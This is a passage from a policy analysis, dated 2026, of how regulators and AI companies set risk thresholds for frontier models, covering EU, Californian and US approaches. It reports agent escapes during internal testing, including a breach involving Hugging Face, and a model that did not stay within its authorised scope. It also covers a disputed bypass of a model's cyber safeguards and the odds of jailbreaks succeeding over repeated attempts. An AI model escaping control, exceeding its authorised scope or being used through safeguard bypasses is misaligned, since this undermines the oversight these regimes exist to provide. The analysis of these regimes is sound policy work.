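It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could penalise an escape but might struggle to require precautions against one. A stronger argument may be that the incidents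 revealed a failure to assess risk during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted that risk management covers development before release.

Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of a fine or restriction is little evidence of whether the system works. But it means nobody yet knows whether the Commission would reject a threshold that a developer set too high.

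To do that, it would need people who could argue with the developer's engineers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier and working out what it meant for the Office's work. There has been some progress since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum.

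### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first state law of this kind. New York has followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. SB 53's strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). It must then follow the framework. When it releases a model, it must also publicly report whether the model reached any of those thresholds and whether outsiders took part in the assessment, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

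| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers for four named risks, with at least one not yet reached | The developer describes whatever thresholds it uses |
| Release | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | The developer must follow its own framework |
| Publication | Full documents to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Framework and model reports on the developer's website |
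| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can evaluate models itself | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of the Californian bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors met opponents' concerns by removing this requirement, along with a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the law covers. Without an audit, the public can compare a company's report with its framework but cannot easily tell whether the report is accurate. Every three months, the state does receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Officials could learn something from these summaries about agents that have not reached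 the market, which are the models the European lawyers disagree about.

The laws also differ in which harms they count. The New York bill, as it stood in 2025, covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the Californian law has no such qualifiers, so a developer there has to plan for more scenarios.

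SB 53 mainly requires companies to keep their own commitments, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anyone can see when a developer breaks a commitment to pause at a score of 50 per cent, but it is hard to see when one breaks a commitment to take "appropriate measures" at "meaningful" levels of risk. The European system partly addresses this, because the Commission can also demand that a developer reduce a risk, and its fines are larger. The Californian maximum per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

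### How good the companies' thresholds are

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

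Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored only 54.

Thresholds were among the weakest parts. Most companies relied on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a practice that Jackson and colleagues criticise in cyber thresholds. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds for danger. No company stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can derive a threshold from the tolerance in the way shown by the invented calculation with 20 deaths a year.

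The study is good evidence about what outsiders can hold companies to, but much weaker evidence about how safe the companies are, because it scored only the text of each framework. A company may do more or less than it writes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for having a precise threshold that was far too high. The low scores also depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, which several of its researchers had helped to develop and which they describe as an aspirational standard. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

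### Whether a number makes a threshold better

SaferAI's researchers write that no company gave measurable thresholds for its safeguards. This appears to conflict with the framework xAI published in August 2025, which contained two. xAI's models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries (requests for dangerous help) and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its beliefs when a user pressures it.

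Anyone with the same questions could check whether a model met these limits, which is an advantage over "meaningful uplift". But the first limit depends heavily on which questions are in the test. If a model answers 20 of 200 restricted queries, it fails with a rate of 10 per cent. If the developer adds 300 crude requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4 per cent and the same model passes.

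Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts, and about a 90 per cent chance within 45. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. But a limit on the success rate of single attempts is a poor guide to what a patient user could get unless the developer also states how many tries the testers had and how hard they worked on the wording.

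The limit on dishonesty would let a model pass even if it was dishonest in 49 per cent of the benchmark's cases, and it is hard to think of a risk tolerance from which anyone would derive such a high limit.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement has the opposite strengths. It is met when improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The connection to the danger is clear, because if a company improves its models five times as fast, its safety work might not keep up. But somebody has to judge which improvements are equally large. The warning also comes late, since the faster progress must already have lasted for months.

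Numbers make it harder to weaken a threshold unnoticed. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the next version refers only to "historical rates". A reader can see that something was removed, but couldn't tell whether a change from "significant" to "substantial" had weakened the threshold. A developer that published the test, the scoring rule and the reasoning along with the number would avoid most of the problems with xAI's limits, and the Code's requirement for measurable tiers with a justification could push companies to do this.

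### Thresholds and releases in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old policy already had a similar clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguard requirements if another developer built an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would add little to the risk.

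This applies the argument for marginal comparison to a company's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, also points out that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. But every company can reason the same way. Google DeepMind's framework now also allows comparisons with competitors to justify a release, and OpenAI's contains a clause on marginal risk. If each company waits for the others, the commitment to pause may have no effect in a close race, when people would most want it.

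A threshold set by law could break this deadlock, because it would apply to the rival too. Neither the Code nor SB 53 does this, because both let each developer choose its own level. A signatory to the Code would have to justify a competitor clause to the AI Office, but it could use the argument that Anthropic and others already make.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts Anthropic's extensive public reasoning for its changes with the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which came without a clear justification. Both regulators now require developers to give reasons. Under the Code, developers must log how and why a framework changed, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. A Californian developer could therefore raise a threshold, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change four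 weeks later.

OpenAI's September decision was different because the company declared that its model had crossed the threshold. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the steps the company took beforehand, including a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

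OpenAI's framework had committed it to "halt further development" at critical levels, but SaferAI's researchers treat this as a commitment to pause until controls are good enough. The Code also allows companies to restrict the dangerous features, which is more defensible for a hosted model than it would be for published weights. Virkkunen takes a harder line. Speaking about the industry's warnings in general, she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also suggested that such warnings might be partly marketing.

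OpenAI's case is weak on the other half of the pair that Campos and colleagues recommend, the test of the safeguards. OpenAI had described in advance roughly what a Critical model could do, but it had not set a measurable level that the safeguards on such a model would have to reach. Of the companies that SaferAI's researchers compare, it also scored lowest on stating how much security against theft would be enough. Outsiders could see that Astra had crossed the threshold for danger, but the framework contained no threshold they could use to check the decision that the restrictions were sufficient.

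Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will give up a release without an order from a regulator. The reported reason was the model's behaviour, not greater capability. The Code requires developers to include only capabilities in their tiers, though they may also include propensities such as this one, so a framework that met the minimum could have missed the problem.

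Critics charge that companies move their thresholds once a model reaches them. The clearest example, from xAI, predates all of these decisions. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them in cyber tests after its release in July 2025, and the final framework in August left them out. SaferAI's researchers found no public justification that would show whether xAI had learned that the thresholds were wrong or had found them inconvenient. The charge applies less to Anthropic, which openly changed what it would do at a threshold. It does not apply to OpenAI's handling of Astra, because OpenAI kept the threshold and announced that the model had passed it.

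A regulator could deal with the xAI case fairly simply by holding each model to the thresholds in force when its training began. The developer could still revise the thresholds for its next model, and could ask for an exception if a test proved faulty. The developer could still choose a lenient threshold at the start, but it would have to choose before it knew how the model would score.

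## The United States in 2026: a classified threshold and its use

The European Union and California let developers write their own thresholds. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead has the American government set a secret threshold for cyber capabilities. Officials had until 1 August to finish it, but by the end of June they had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

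### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who advises the President on cybersecurity), the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. The departments only have to consult NIST, the testing centre's parent body.

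The wording is not quite clear on whether the NSA Director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists assumes that the Director is involved in both.

Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, the President tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The public gets the model after the partners, so it may wait longer than 30 days.

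The order sets a threshold but no rule for releasing models that cross it. The government would like to see these models early, but their developers' rights stay the same. Reviewers who find a danger cannot block the model under the order, and the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

That last clause limits only the powers that the section itself creates. A later clause preserves any authority departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days after the President signed the order.

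### An export ban in June

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Mythos 5 is a version of the same model without the strict cyber and biological safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing the government over the secrecy. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, citing a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech filed in a separate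 lawsuit.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was probably the Export Administration Regulations. These let Commerce impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The regulations fit model weights best, because weights are technology that someone could send abroad. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, and export law has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members doubted it already applied. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the authority plausible, though a ban on all foreign access would need more justification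 than a control on the weights.

#### The two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable's safeguards. He said that this made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. CNN's Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

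Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal way around them. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

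This dispute was about marginal risk, and a test could have done much to settle it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mythos 5 solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solves 25, and Fable solves 10 with its safeguards working. If Fable solved 27 with the safeguards bypassed, Anthropic would be right that the public had gained very little. If it solved 65, the government would be right that anyone who knew the bypass method had something close to Mythos. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein relays it, contains such figures.

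The benchmark was not due for another 50 days, so officials cannot have based the decision on a capability threshold in the way the order intended. The reported trigger was also a failure of safeguards, which a capability benchmark does not measure. Campos and colleagues' paired thresholds would have covered such a failure, but nobody had set a level that Fable's safeguards had to reach. A weakness in those safeguards also does not explain why the ban included Mythos 5, which lacked the strict safeguards by design. Officials may have worried about the foreign nationals among Mythos 5's users, but according to Anthropic, they did not give that reason in the letter.

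Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, objects that the administration set up a voluntary review and then, ten days later, bypassed it with the fastest and least accountable tool it had. The government has a reasonable answer to part of this objection. If officials believe that a model already in public use is dangerous, they should not have to wait seven weeks for a benchmark, and access to a hosted model can be restored if they turn out to be wrong. But while an emergency explains why officials acted before publishing a standard, it does not explain why they published no technical findings once the models were off and they had time.

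CEPA, a think tank, points out that the shutdown resulted from a measure meant to stop cyberattacks, yet took the models away from people who were defending against them. CEPA also says there was no warning, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that officials first asked Anthropic to act.

### How the models came back

On 27 June Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This meant that the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order makes sense if officials regarded the choice of users as the safeguard, since a utility's security team has an obvious use for the model and is unlikely to misuse it. Officials based the decision on who would have access and did not use any published score.

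Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" is a licensing term. The June order disclaims licensing, but export law allows it.

According to MeriTalk, Anthropic did several things to get there or promised to do them afterwards:

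- It would deploy new classifiers to block harmful cyber requests. While it refined them, an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle some routine coding and debugging.
- It would give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information about misuse and about ways past its safeguards, and put resources into joint research.
- It had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how severe a bypass is.

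Anthropic announced these measures itself, so outsiders cannot tell which of them Commerce had demanded. The June order, though, only invites developers to offer early access. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before launch, but it made the broader promise at the end of an export ban, when it had little room to refuse.

The work on severity may prove the most useful. With an agreed scale, a government could say in advance, for example, that a level 4 bypass requires withdrawing the model and a level 2 bypass requires a fix within two weeks. No such scale existed in June, so Anthropic could call the finding trivial and Sacks could call it a weapon without either contradicting a published standard.

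### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. There was no public order, and Protect Democracy notes that nobody has published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

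The stated reason was the model's advanced capabilities, so this case is closer to a capability threshold than the Anthropic one. But the benchmark was still five weeks away, and Gold reports neither a capability level that prompted the request nor a condition for ending it. Without these, nobody outside could judge whether the restriction lasted too long or ended too soon.

The timing was better, however, because customers don't lose a tool overnight when the request comes before release. Defenders also get a head start if the approved partners include the right people. This is roughly the result envisaged in the order, but it came from a phone call or a meeting rather than a rule.

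### A finished framework that nobody may read

The administration completed its voluntary framework around the August deadline and decided not to publish it. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Uninvited companies relied on press reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and does not require anyone to publish the framework.

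Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They also said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The classified benchmark may define the cyber part precisely. If it doesn't, the government has a threshold in name only, because officials could treat almost any leading model as covered or not.

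The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework leaves open ones out and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. One practical reason is that the scheme depends on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", and China does not care about that, a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand their open models to the NSA before publishing them.

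That reason does not apply to American companies that publish weights. Developers are asked to submit a model for review if they plan to host it, and could therefore withdraw it, but not if they plan to publish its weights permanently. NTIA's argument in 2024 supported the opposite approach. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

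Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results than testing an early version, but by then the developer has already used the model internally for months. The framework reportedly partly addresses internal use by keeping the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs and limited access for the company's employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that earlier proposals often overlooked internal use. But a restriction that starts a month before release would not cover earlier tests, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

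Officials from several agencies carry out the review. Together they may notice more than a single agency would, but if they disagree, a developer may not know which agency's answer counts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written before the framework was finished, identified other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding details of every leading model would also be a tempting target for hackers.

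### Which parts need to be secret

The White House has defended its decision by saying that tests related to national security may contain classified information. People familiar with the meetings also told The Daily Signal that the framework will keep changing as the technology develops. Critics from different political camps want the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stronger rules, compares it to a rulebook that only the regulated companies can read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for lighter regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

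Much of this argument treats the scheme as one document that is either secret or public. Its parts differ a good deal:

| Part of the scheme | Best reason for secrecy | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them; attackers could copy the methods | Outside experts cannot find faulty tests |
| Threshold | Adversaries could learn what the NSA considers dangerous | Developers cannot plan; outsiders cannot check for equal treatment |
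| Procedure and deadlines | Officials want to be able to change them | Companies outside the meetings do not know the rules |
| Names of trusted partners | Hackers would get a list of targets; developers' customer lists are confidential | Nobody can see who received an advantage |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks and weakest for the procedure, since an adversary gains almost nothing from knowing who decides, how long a decision takes or how a company can object.

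The threshold is the difficult part, and export law has precedents for and against publishing it. Commerce's rules on advanced chips state the processing performance at which a chip needs a licence. President Biden's short-lived controls on model weights used a published figure of 10^26 training operations. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to the goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries that publishes its control lists. In all these cases the trigger is public, but officials can keep their intelligence and reasoning about a particular buyer secret. However, export law also lets Commerce use an "is informed" letter to restrict one company's product without first publishing a general standard.

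A chip's performance is easier to publish than a cyber threshold, because a cyber score can't be interpreted without knowing the test. The government would have to describe the test in words, for instance as a model taking over a simulated company network, unaided and with no security team on watch, in at least half of its attempts. Such a description would tell an adversary little, and AISI already publishes similar ones along with the scores of named models.

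Defenders of secrecy have a better point when they say that the science is too young for fixed public rules. A threshold that companies and courts rely on is hard to change, even when it no longer suits current models. A government can reduce this problem by numbering each version of the threshold and giving it an expiry date, but people would still dispute each revision. A secret threshold is easier to revise only because outsiders cannot ask why it changed.

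Early access for defenders is probably the best part of the American scheme. A utility that receives a closed model a month before the public has an extra month to repair its systems before an open model matches it. Publishing the rules for choosing partners would not shorten that head start.

#### Notice, appeal and favouritism

Developers can ask whether their own model counts as covered, and officials may share assessments with them, but outsiders cannot ask. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and open-weight companies do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Protect Democracy adds that California legislators had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

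The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. This would matter little in a voluntary scheme, because a developer could ignore a finding it disliked. But ignoring a finding or turning down a review has looked riskier since June, when Commerce switched off one developer's models in an evening.

Some evidence supports the charge of favouritism. The Pentagon had earlier tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the export ban. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, and the complaint about Fable came from one of Anthropic's own investors.

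OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order with a 90-minute deadline. The difference might reflect how dangerous each model was, Fable already being public, Anthropic's refusal to act, or its poor relations with the administration. If the threshold were published, outsiders could at least confirm or rule out the first explanation. Publishing it would also help honest officials, because the government cannot currently show that it treated the two companies alike.

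### The lawsuit and Congress

Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It asked the court to make the government produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of September.

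The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known website, summarises the government's letter and reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, the only record officials cited on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

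The government claims that disclosure could gravely damage national security, relying on an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. But in August a White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified, the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the framework later. The government also claims that it cannot release even a single passage separately. That is hard to believe, because the press has reported since August that the framework leaves open models unrestricted after release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

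The messages to companies are the best public evidence that officials are using the scheme. They date from 25 June to 17 September and average more than two a week, but the government's list does not name the models. The first message is oddly early, more than five weeks before the framework and the benchmark were due. Either officials had a working threshold by late June, or they were clearing partners without one and later applied the term "covered model" to those decisions. If they had a threshold, it could have influenced the GPT-5.6 request and the return of Mythos 5, and the public accounts of both would be incomplete.

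Another unanswered question, raised by Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access, and its reports supply much of what the public knows about the cyber capabilities of American models.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. Lau and colleagues report that in November she was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. The American AI Security Act would keep the NSA in charge but make its review compulsory.

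The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, which six companies signed in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how companies monitor their models and don't set a capability level at which companies must delay a release.

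Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised investigations that will cover the White House's ties to the industry. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the framework and read it in a secure room even if it stays classified. The White House may resist, since it has already claimed in the lawsuit that some of the withheld records are privileged presidential communications.
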